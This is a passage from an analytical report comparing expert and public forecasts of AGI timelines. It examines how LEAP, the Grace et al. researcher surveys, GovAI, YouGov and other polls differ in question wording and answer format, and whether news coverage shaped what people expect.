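The two groups' forecasts overlap heavily on other questions too. Murphy and colleagues report that a randomly chosen expert is 16% more likely than chance to forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. This means the expert gives the faster forecast in about 58 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance.

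On some questions, experts and the public barely differed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the two groups gave similar forecasts for AI's share of American electricity, which the experts put at 7% in 2030. They may have agreed because many panellists started from projections published by consultancies and news organisations, which anyone can look up.

They also gave similar chances that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems. The experts' median forecast was a 60% chance by 2040. Their agreement doesn't mean that they were right about the timing. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026.

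### AGI and eight-hour tasks

LEAP asked directly about AGI in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its strict definition requires AI to outperform top professionals at non-physical work, and AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panel agrees that it exists.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

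Combining the two answers makes the experts look more cautious. Together, the answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% in about 2057 if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the wave reports when experts and superforecasters expect AGI, but not when the public does. The closest comparison is a question about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Panellists forecast when an AI would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

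| Forecast (Wave 8) | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% time horizon reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

All three groups expected nearly the same progress by the end of 2026, but the public put the eight-hour milestone seven years later than the experts did and nine years later than the superforecasters did.

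The public's two answers are hard to reconcile. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, so a forecast of 3 hours by December implied a doubling in about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes only about 1.4 more doublings, so if that took until 2037, each doubling would take about seven years.

The experts' answers also imply a sharp slowdown, to about three years per doubling, while the superforecasters' answers imply a little over a year. Members of the public may not have been extending a trend. Eight hours is a full working day, and they may have chosen a year that felt distant enough for a machine that could do a day's skilled work.

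The eight-hour question also gives a rough lower limit for the public's AGI date. An AI that outperformed top professionals in every office job, including software engineering, should easily succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks. A panellist who expects the software milestone in 2037 should therefore expect AGI in 2037 or later, which could still be before the experts' 2050. The public could expect every software milestone later than experts do and still expect AGI sooner, so these results don't establish a reversal for AGI itself.

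### How important will AI be?

LEAP has asked all three groups twice how AI in 2040 will compare with earlier technologies. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician and writer Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society:

- **Level 7** is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards.
- **Level 8** is a technology of the century, such as electricity.
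- **Level 9** is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.
- **Level 10** is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans.

Panellists spread 100% across the levels, and the analysts calculate the average level each person expects. Someone who gives levels 7 and 9 a 50% chance each has an average of 8, despite giving level 8 no chance.

| Average expected level for 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
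|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In nine months, the superforecasters roughly halved their distance from the experts, while the gap between the public and the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81 levels. The comparison for experts and superforecasters includes only the 264 people who answered both times, so new recruits can't explain the change in their answers.

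The average also doesn't show how much individual forecasts moved in both directions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the other 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer. But the experts came to agree more on a single outcome, with the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rising from 38% to 53%.

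This question is about how much AI will matter, not when it will match people. Someone could expect AGI in 2035 and still think that regulation or slow adoption would limit its effects by 2040. But someone who expected machines to do most human work by then would be unlikely to rank AI's impact with that of credit cards.

The public expects AI to have a low impact, but is less optimistic about its effects than experts are. In Wave 8, 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Yet the public also considers a serious accident or attack less likely than the other two groups do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers Wave 9, reports median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion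 in damage by the end of 2050: 35% for the public, 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

Some of the disagreement seems to be about what capable AI would accomplish rather than how soon it will exist. Wave 10 panellists forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the public's forecasts for the two cases were closer together, so the public expected less benefit from rapid progress than the experts did.

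### A survey in which the public isn't slower

A separate survey weakens the claim that the public expects less from AI in every respect. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI industry staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The questionnaire took about eight hours on average, so the 401 members of the public who finished it were probably more patient than most people.

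Respondents divided 100% among three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can complete half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can complete almost all of the freelance software jobs that would take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, which is close to many definitions of AGI.

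| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The public considered rapid progress more likely than economists or superforecasters did, and expected more economic growth to follow. For the rapid scenario, the public's median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s was 4.5%, compared with 3.5% for economists and 4.0% for superforecasters. Only the combined group of AI industry and policy specialists expected more, at 5.3%.

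The 18.1% doesn't necessarily mean that the typical member of the public is more bullish. The figures are averages, and the public's answers for the rapid scenario were more spread out than any other group's. People with no idea may split their 100% evenly, giving each of the three scenarios 33%. If a quarter of the public did this and everyone else gave the rapid scenario 13%, the average would be 18%, even though most of the public agreed with the superforecasters.

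The comparison also depends on which experts it includes, although in LEAP, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave broadly similar forecasts. Karger and colleagues likewise found that differences between their groups were small compared with the disagreements within them.

### The problem with LEAP's scenario question

In its first wave, LEAP asked its expert panellists to forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress), at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress that had occurred. The average forecast for the rapid scenario was 23%. LEAP's white paper originally reported this figure as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress, which the question had not asked for.

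Yarrow Bouchard spotted the mistake, and another critic, the blogger titotal, then showed why it matters. The share of a panel that will say something isn't the same as the chance that it is true. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 14% chance, like the average economist in the Chicago survey. She thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% would choose it even if it didn't. She should then expect an average share of about 21% (14% of 90% plus 86% of 10%). That is the correct answer to the question she was asked, but it is about 50% higher than the chance she actually gives to rapid progress.

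The forecaster's best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so her best forecast is the average, 21%. If LEAP used absolute error instead, her best forecast would be 10%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

Few panellists can have worked all this out during a survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. Some people probably gave the share of panellists and others the chance of rapid progress. Nobody can now separate the two kinds of answer, so the 23% is not a reliable estimate of either. Members of the public answered the same question and are, if anything, more likely to have misunderstood it.

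The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction and changed the wording in both the white paper and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had announced the panel. According to the revised text, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

It also defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question would be impossible to score, whereas a vote of the panel can be counted. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind LEAP, added that each of the paper's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the error didn't undermine the rest of the report, but wanted LEAP to ask people directly what they believed and to add separate questions that could be scored. That seems right, since most readers want the direct answer.

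The new wording doesn't address another of Bouchard's objections. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, so someone who expects less has no suitable option. Offering three ambitious scenarios may also make people think that ambitious progress is normal.

The AGI question in Wave 8 also depends on the panel's opinion, but it is less confusing because it asks for a probability. An expert who thinks colleagues will be slow to admit that AGI exists should give a later date than she expects the technology to arrive. The 2050 median may therefore be a little later than when experts actually expect AGI.

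### Why did the order change?

The researchers' 50% date for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and LEAP's experts raised their estimate of AI's importance in only nine months. Such shifts would narrow the gap between the experts' date and the public's earlier one, but they can't have reversed it, because the public's date in 2018 was 2026, much earlier than 2047. For experts to end up expecting faster progress than the public, the public's answers must have become more cautious as well.

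There is little sign that public opinion changed that much. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who thought AI had overtaken people or was likely to do so fell by only a few percentage points between 2023 and 2026. Differences in the questions and in who answered them are more plausible explanations.

LEAP's questions are much more concrete than GovAI's. A question about machines that can do "almost all" tasks lets people picture anything from a clever phone to a robot surgeon. A respondent who has just read that AI assists with 2% of work hours can start from that number, and 54% would seem very far from it. Experts see the same number but may know more about how quickly such figures have been growing, which would lead them to higher forecasts.

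However, concreteness can't be the whole explanation. The public's answers are also lower on the Technological Richter Scale, which isn't tied to any measured quantity. The Chicago scenarios describe particular jobs and robots in detail, yet the public gave the fastest scenario more weight than economists did.

The panel is probably part of the reason. GovAI's respondents in 2018 seemed to give high probabilities in general, including 49% for a global disaster from weapons of mass destruction within ten years. LEAP's public gave 35% to a far smaller disaster over about 25 years. LEAP counted only events driven by AI, but the contrast still suggests that paid, practised forecasters give high probabilities less readily than people answering an ordinary poll.

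Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless answers explained the public's forecasts. They compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group systematically expected more progress. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation for the gap with experts. Other Americans might still answer differently from the panel, because nearly everyone in the comparison had already been willing to take part in long forecasting studies.

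Both the questions and the respondents changed between 2018 and 2025, so it is impossible to tell from the existing surveys how much each contributed to the reversal. Asking half of LEAP's public panel GovAI's old question and the other half LEAP's AGI question would separate the two effects. If the first half still gave HLMI an even chance within ten years while the second half chose a date decades away, most of the reversal would be due to the questions.

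## How much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the question?

Wording probably explains most of the difference between a poll that gives "two years" and one that gives "never", but it explains much less of the gap between members of the public and experts who answered the same question. The best measurement of wording's effect comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would outperform people at every task and another group when they would do so in every occupation. The first group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047, and the second group's in 2116.

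### Every task or every occupation

Chance decided which question each researcher got, and both groups were large, so it's very unlikely that one of them simply contained more sceptics.

In all three surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the date for occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for tasks. The two dates should nearly coincide, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. A surgeon, for example, reads scans, cuts, stitches and explains the risks to patients. If machines could do each of those things better and more cheaply than any surgeon, it's hard to see what would be left of the job.

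Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point to two other differences between the questions. Only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone worried about a world war would have had a reason to give a later date for occupations, though hardly 69 years later. The other difference looks more important. Before dating full automation, the researchers asked about occupations had to date the automation of four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate, such as priest, will probably name a distant year. If that is the explanation, 2116 may be the more considered answer, since these researchers had thought about the hard cases first.

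In a third question, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they started working in it, then projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24-year forecast for tasks than to the 93-year forecast for occupations. But each projection covers a single research area, and machines could not do everything until the slowest area reached human level.

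Writers who quote the survey's dates mostly give only the earlier one, for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found that six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. When he gave the two sets of answers equal weight and combined them by a different method, the 50% year was 2073. He concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on this subject "undefined or unstable". Whether the public seems to expect AGI earlier or later than the experts do can therefore depend on which date a journalist picks.

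### A year or a percentage

Within each group, a random half of the researchers gave years and the other half gave percentages. Adamczewski tabulated the answers before any curve-fitting, and the medians show both wording effects.

| | Asked for the year of a 50% chance | Asked for the chance within a fixed period |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

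For tasks, the estimated wait until a 50% chance doubled when researchers gave percentages instead of years. Grace and colleagues' fitted curves show the same doubling, from 17 years to 34, which moves the date from 2040 to 2057.

The effect also appears for a job everyone understands, so vagueness about AGI can't be the cause. Of the researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Those asked for the chance by 2043 gave a median of 50%, which implies a later typical date than the first group gave.

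Part of the reason may be that sceptics can answer zero when asked for a percentage, as the median researcher did for full automation of labour within ten years. Respondents who are asked for the year when the chance reaches 10% have to name a year, and so have to imagine the event happening.

### Words without definitions

The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey did not define AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence for respondents. Their median estimates were two years for AGI and five years for each of the other two. Researchers usually treat AGI and human-level AI as roughly the same thing and expect superintelligence later. The Sentience Institute points out that the definitions on the forecasting site Metaculus suggest another order, with human-level AI the easiest to achieve, then AGI, then superintelligence.

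Unlike "general", "human-level" invites comparison with an actual person, so the respondents weren't necessarily being careless, though nobody asked them what they had in mind.

The same survey shows how easily wording changes people's answers to a question that needs no technical knowledge. When the Institute asked whether people supported government regulation that slows AI development, 71% said yes, but when it asked whether they opposed it, 37% said yes. Those figures total 108%, even without counting anyone undecided. Some people probably tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them.

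### "Never", "already" and the dates on offer

Researchers typed their answers into blank fields, with no "never" option. In Adamczewski's tabulation, the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, so a few people must have entered enormous numbers, presumably because they thought it would never happen. The median of 70 years counts these people, although the exact size of their numbers doesn't affect it. AIMS offered "never" as an answer but dropped the people who chose it, so its results leave out the equivalent group.

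That choice and a change of threshold are enough to turn "two years" into "never" in a single population. Imagine 100 adults:

- When a pollster asks how far away "AGI" is, 20 say it already exists, 30 say two years, 25 say ten years or more, and 25 say never. The pollster drops the 25 who said never and counts "already" as zero. The middle of the remaining 75 answers is two years.
- A second pollster asks the same people whether machines will ever do all types of jobs as well as humans. Seventy say no, because they can't imagine a machine midwife. This pollster keeps every answer, and the median is "never".

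Nobody changed their mind between the two polls. The numbers are invented, but the methods resemble those of AIMS and of the Swedish survey in which 72% of answers amounted to "never".

An "already" option can matter just as much, and may account for a good part of the gap between the British and Swedish polls.

Respondents may also take a list of dates as a guide to what a normal answer is. The Swedish team offered six periods, five of them within the next 20 years. Walsh offered six years, the fourth being 2050. A respondent with no firm view who picked an option near the middle would say about a decade away in the Swedish survey and closer to mid-century in Walsh's.

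No published experiment seems to have tested how much question wording affects AGI forecasts. The nearest evidence is from a question about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event that adapted one of Grace and colleagues' questions but had people choose a band instead of writing a number. The median attendee chose 40–60%, compared with a median of 5% among the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed. The bands may have contributed to the gap, but people who attend an event on AI risk are not typical, the survey took place more than two years later, and the wording had changed slightly.

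### When "50%" means "no idea"

Pollsters who ask for probabilities have known since the 1990s that too many people answer 50. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) looked at surveys about unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and found a spike at 50% even though that answer is far too high. They concluded that some people were using "fifty-fifty" to mean they had no idea. The spike appeared when people had to come up with their own number and disappeared when they chose from a scale with marked options.

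The apparent overuse of 50% also occurs outside the original studies. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, describe it as a typical finding when people answer open questions.

People who answer 50% because they have no idea could easily distort a forecast of AGI. Suppose 100 people estimate the chance of AGI within ten years. Thirty have no idea and write 50%, 45 give a lower figure, and 25 give a higher one. The median is 50%, so a headline could report that the public gives AGI an even chance, although 45 of the 70 people with a view think it unlikely.

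Deleting every answer of 50 would also be a mistake, since some people mean it. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) examines how to redistribute the excess 50s across the rest of the scale.

GovAI's 2018 survey of Americans was partly protected from this problem because respondents chose from marked bands and could say "don't know". The researchers' survey is arguably more exposed, because its fields were blank and the median answer for the chance of machines doing every task within 40 years was 50%. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can check. A tall spike at exactly 50, with hardly any answers at 45 or 55, would strongly suggest that some researchers entered 50% to mean "don't know".

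### One chance in how many?

The most extreme wording effect so far comes from *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), for which Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and 2% that AI would cause it.

In a follow-up, the team asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". It first showed them ten examples, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

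| | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The format and the examples changed together, so it isn't clear which caused the difference between the two medians. People answering in percentages tend to use whole numbers, which leaves them almost no options below 1%. But a list of examples that includes lightning strikes and future presidents also seems likely to encourage very small answers. Neither median is very reliable, and the truth could lie anywhere between them.

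The comparison with experts depends just as much on the question's format. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* reports that superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts put it at 6%. When asked for percentages, the public seems to agree with the experts. Nobody knows whether experts would still say 6% in the other format, but if they did, the two groups' estimates would differ by a factor of almost a million. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' training may make them less susceptible to this effect, and report that those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes.

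Even surveys that ask for a percentage don't give a stable figure for the public. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey in which Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%.

Asking for odds instead of a percentage would probably not turn the American public's 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within ten years into one in a million, because "1 in 2" is a natural way to express an even chance. Small probabilities are more likely to be overstated. Someone who thinks AGI next year is about as likely as being struck by lightning may still write 2% or 5%, because that feels like a small number. GovAI's lowest band was "less than 5%", which its analysts scored at the midpoint of 2.5%, so even someone who thought HLMI was impossible was counted as giving it one chance in 40. These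 overstatements affect averages more than medians, because every inflated answer raises the average a little. A 2% chance of AGI within a year is best read as "very unlikely", and multiplying it by the size of a possible disaster gives a false impression of precision.

### The main polls by format

| Survey | What has to arrive | Form of the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| News readers, 2017 (Walsh) | Machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human | Year for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, from a list that includes "never" | 50% by 2039 |
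| US adults, 2018 (GovAI) | Machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years, in bands, or "don't know" | 54% within ten years |
| US adults, 2023 (Sentience Institute) | "AGI", undefined | Number of years, "already" or "never" | Two years, without "never" |
| British adults, 2024 (Public First) | AI as smart as a human | Decade, or "already" | 47% expect it by the end of the 2030s |
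| Swedish adults, 2024 (Fors Connolly and colleagues) | Machines that do all types of jobs as well as humans | Will or won't happen, then one of six periods | "Never" (72%) |
| US adults, 2026 (YouGov) | AI more intelligent than people | How likely "eventually", or "already" | 54% say likely or already |
| US public, 2025–26 (Karger and colleagues) | AI better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 | 100% divided among three scenarios | 18% on average |
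| US public panel, 2026 (LEAP) | AI that succeeds on 80% of eight-hour software tasks | Year | 2037 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better and more cheaply | Random half give years, half give percentages | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Random half give years, half give percentages | 50% by 2116 |

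No two of the surveys of the public in this table share both a threshold and a form of answer.

### Which comparisons are fair?

Comparisons between groups that answered the same question are the safest, even if the question was poor, because both groups faced the same distortions. Walsh's readers and experts can be compared this way, and so can the public and expert panels in LEAP, except on the muddled scenario question. Laymen and specialists can still interpret the same wording differently, but that is a smaller problem than different wordings.

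GovAI's survey of the public can be compared with the survey of researchers by using the probabilities respondents gave. In 2018, the median American put the chance at 54% within ten years and 70% within 20. In 2023, the median researcher, asked in the same format about machines doing every task, said 10% and 30%. The researchers were asked about a harder threshold, but they also answered after ChatGPT's release, when their field had become more bullish. This comparison seems better than setting the public's derived date of 2026 against 2061, because it doesn't depend on a fitted curve.

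The "two years" from AIMS shouldn't be set against 2047, and YouGov's question about "eventually" can't be compared with any date at all.

The Swedish survey asked about all types of jobs, so the researchers' question about occupations is a closer match than the question that produced the 2047 forecast. The median researcher who answered the occupations question with percentages gave a 2% chance within 20 years and 10% within 50. Someone with that forecast might well have ticked "more than 20 years" or "will not lead to" on the Swedish form. Ordinary Swedes and AI researchers may therefore disagree much less than a comparison of "never" with 2047 suggests.

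Better wording wouldn't remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### A better question

A sound question would describe the system without using the label "artificial general intelligence". A pollster could ask, "Think of a computer system, without a robot body, that could do the whole job of an accountant, a lawyer, a software engineer or almost any other office worker as well as a good professional, and for no more money. Does a system like this exist today?" People who say yes would need no further questions, and the pollster can report them separately. The pollster would ask everyone else how likely it is that such a system will ever exist, and then when they expect it.

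For the second part, a random half of the sample should give years and the other half percentages, as in the researchers' survey. It isn't obvious which format is better. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared them in a study of 1,147 people, who answered two sets of forecasting questions twice, once in each format. Their simulations showed that asking for values at fixed probabilities can recover a forecaster's underlying skill, but skill on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to AGI. Using both formats would at least show how much the answers depend on the format.

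Percentage questions need a marked scale that goes well below 1%, and a separate "I have no idea" button so that nobody has to choose 50% to say they don't know. Pollsters should also test the question in interviews before using it, as AI Impacts did for its new questions with computer science graduate students. Interviews with bus drivers and retired teachers would quickly show whether "almost any office worker" makes them think of a lawyer or a receptionist.

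Surveys should give researchers and the public exactly the same wording in the same month, and report the shares who answered "already", "never" and "no idea" as well as the median.

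## Have news coverage and personal use of chatbots shaped what people expect?

News coverage and chatbot use may have shaped expectations, but no published study seems to have measured their effect on the year in which people expect AGI. The closest study is an experiment in which Americans read that AI able to replace workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. These forecasts hardly changed their own estimates of when machines would take over jobs. The evidence on chatbots is even weaker. People who use AI a lot rate it more highly than people who rarely or never use it, but they may have thought highly of it before they started.

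### How much people have heard

According to Dupont and colleagues, 44% of Americans in Public First's 2024 poll said they hadn't known that leading labs were trying to create superintelligence. Many of these people must still have given a date for human-level AI, but they can't have based it on news of the labs' stated goals. Only 32% of respondents were confident that they could explain how modern AI models work.

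Whether public forecasts moved with news coverage cannot yet be tested directly, because there is no readily available count of stories between 2022 and 2026 that mentioned AGI or a company leader's prediction of when it would arrive. A rough substitute for that count is how much Americans say they have heard about AI in general. The table shows this beside the share who feel more concerned than excited about AI, as reported by Pew Research Center (2026).

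| | Have heard or read a lot about AI | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 38% |
| August 2023 | 33% | 52% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 50% |
| 2026 (February and June) | 48% | 52% |

Concern had been flat before ChatGPT, at 37% in November 2021, although the question was worded a little differently then. It rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, a period that included the release of GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause. Over the next three years, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose another 15 points, but concern didn't rise.

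Concern did not keep climbing, as it should have if each additional story made people a bit more worried. The early coverage may have been unusually alarming, or it may have quickly reached everyone who was easy to alarm. The amount people hear about AI doesn't predict even their feelings very well, and Pew's question wasn't about when they expect artificial general intelligence.

Some people may get their idea of AI from films. Public First asked respondents whether the United States should stay ahead in AI or develop it responsibly, even if other countries took the lead. One woman who chose responsible development explained, "If you watched Terminator movie you wouldn't be asking such questions." That is a single answer, but other results from the poll also suggest that many people's idea of AI is older than chatbots. Respondents tended to think AI models were good at maths and bad at sounding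 sympathetic, like pocket calculators or most robots in films. Dupont and colleagues point out that AI models in 2024 were almost the opposite.

No study seems to have compared the AGI forecasts of people who watch a lot of science fiction with those of people who don't. In the closest research, *World-making for a future with sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) found that people's forecasts about sentient AI were related to their politics, how much of a mind they saw in AI, and how readily they treated non-human things as human. Films and chatbots could plausibly make machines seem more human. But the study concerned sentience rather than AGI, and people who already see minds in machines may simply enjoy science fiction films more.

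### Telling people what experts expect

Anil Menon, a political scientist at UC Merced, and Baobao Zhang, who had worked on GovAI's 2018 survey, ran the experiment on arrival dates in March 2024. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the design. Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read a short text about experts who predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, teachers and nurses. Each group's text gave a different arrival date for this "transformative AI", either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read nothing about timelines.

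Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's. They rated their confidence in those estimates, their worry about losing work, and their support for policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

People who had read about AI's rapid development expected automation somewhat sooner, but the date in the text didn't meaningfully change when they expected job losses. Support for the policies didn't change either. Menon and Zhang concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn".

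The results on worry are less clear. UC Merced reports in one place that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, and in another that only the 2060 text significantly increased worry about job loss. The second account fits better with the abstract, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which reports that shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern, but that the three texts did when the analysts combined their results.

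Combining the groups helps because each was fairly small. If the four were the same size, each had about 610 people, and a gap of five or six percentage points between two of them could easily be due to chance. Comparing all 1,830 readers with the 610 non-readers reduces that margin to between four and five points. All three texts may therefore have raised worry by about the same small amount, with only the 2060 group's increase reaching statistical significance by chance.

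Menon and Zhang suggest instead that people found 2060 more believable than a warning of imminent disruption. That could be right, but the experiment didn't test how believable people found the forecasts.

The early dates might also have had little effect because many Americans already expected human-level machines soon, as the GovAI and AIMS surveys had found. Someone who already expects AI to match people by 2028 learns little from a text that gives 2030, and a text that gives 2060 should, if anything, make them expect it later. An experiment that recorded each person's expected date before and after they read the text could separate the people who learned something new from those who didn't.

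The study is good evidence that reading one short text has little effect. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of headlines, because the group that read nothing had seen those too. Its questions were about jobs, so it doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind about AGI.

### The warnings and proofs of 2026

September 2026 seemed a good time to test whether warnings from the industry change people's minds. Early that month, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay urging the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. According to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

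Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, within days of the essay. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant, and 26% called it moderate. Most reports rounded the 63% total up to two thirds. Landymore adds that 22% thought the risk was very small or non-existent.

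The poll has no earlier reading to compare with, so it can't show whether the warnings changed people's views. Public First asked a related question in 2024, and 22% of Americans thought there was a greater than 10% chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction within 100 years. A person could call a 5% chance of extinction "moderate", so the two results may reflect much the same opinion. YouGov has asked more than once whether people are concerned that AI will end the human race, and the share of Americans who were concerned had already risen by spring 2026, months before Amodei's essay.

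Polls on the speed of AI development don't show a jump after the warnings either. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and three weeks later it found 65%. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that an AP-NORC poll in October, after the warnings, found 64%. YouGov's two results differed by six points, so these polls could easily have missed a small effect of the warnings, but probably not a large one.

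About half of respondents in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they are saying, while 26% thought it was marketing. This doesn't show that respondents had already heard the warnings, because the warnings were mentioned in the question.

The other autumn polls also concentrated on harm rather than on when AGI will arrive. The headline result of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was that 73% of people were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others, which doesn't require AGI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. That comes closer to AGI but doesn't show when people expect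 it.

Mathematics might seem to offer a cleaner test, because AI's achievements there were so striking. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026), it became clear in mid-May that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in existence. In August OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The mathematician Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that he hadn't necessarily expected to live to see one of them, a problem in Ramsey theory, solved.

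On 21 November, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans whether AI would one day solve problems that the best human mathematicians cannot. AI had already solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so people who had followed the news might have been unsure whether to answer "yes" or "it already has".

Even if nearly everyone answered "yes", that wouldn't show that the proofs had changed people's minds. Someone who has always assumed that computers are very good at maths would answer "yes" without having heard of the proofs. Public First's respondents already thought maths was AI's greatest strength in 2024, when it was a weakness. To detect an effect of the news, YouGov would have had to ask the same question before May.

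LEAP's 2025 question about the Millennium Prize Problems provides a better baseline. Asking the same public panel about the remaining problems would show how much the news had changed their answers, but not whether they expected AGI sooner. Gowers was deeply impressed by the August results but didn't think AI was better than all humans at all aspects of maths. If it were, he reasoned, its speed would have produced a flood of discoveries.

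### Do people who use AI think more of it?

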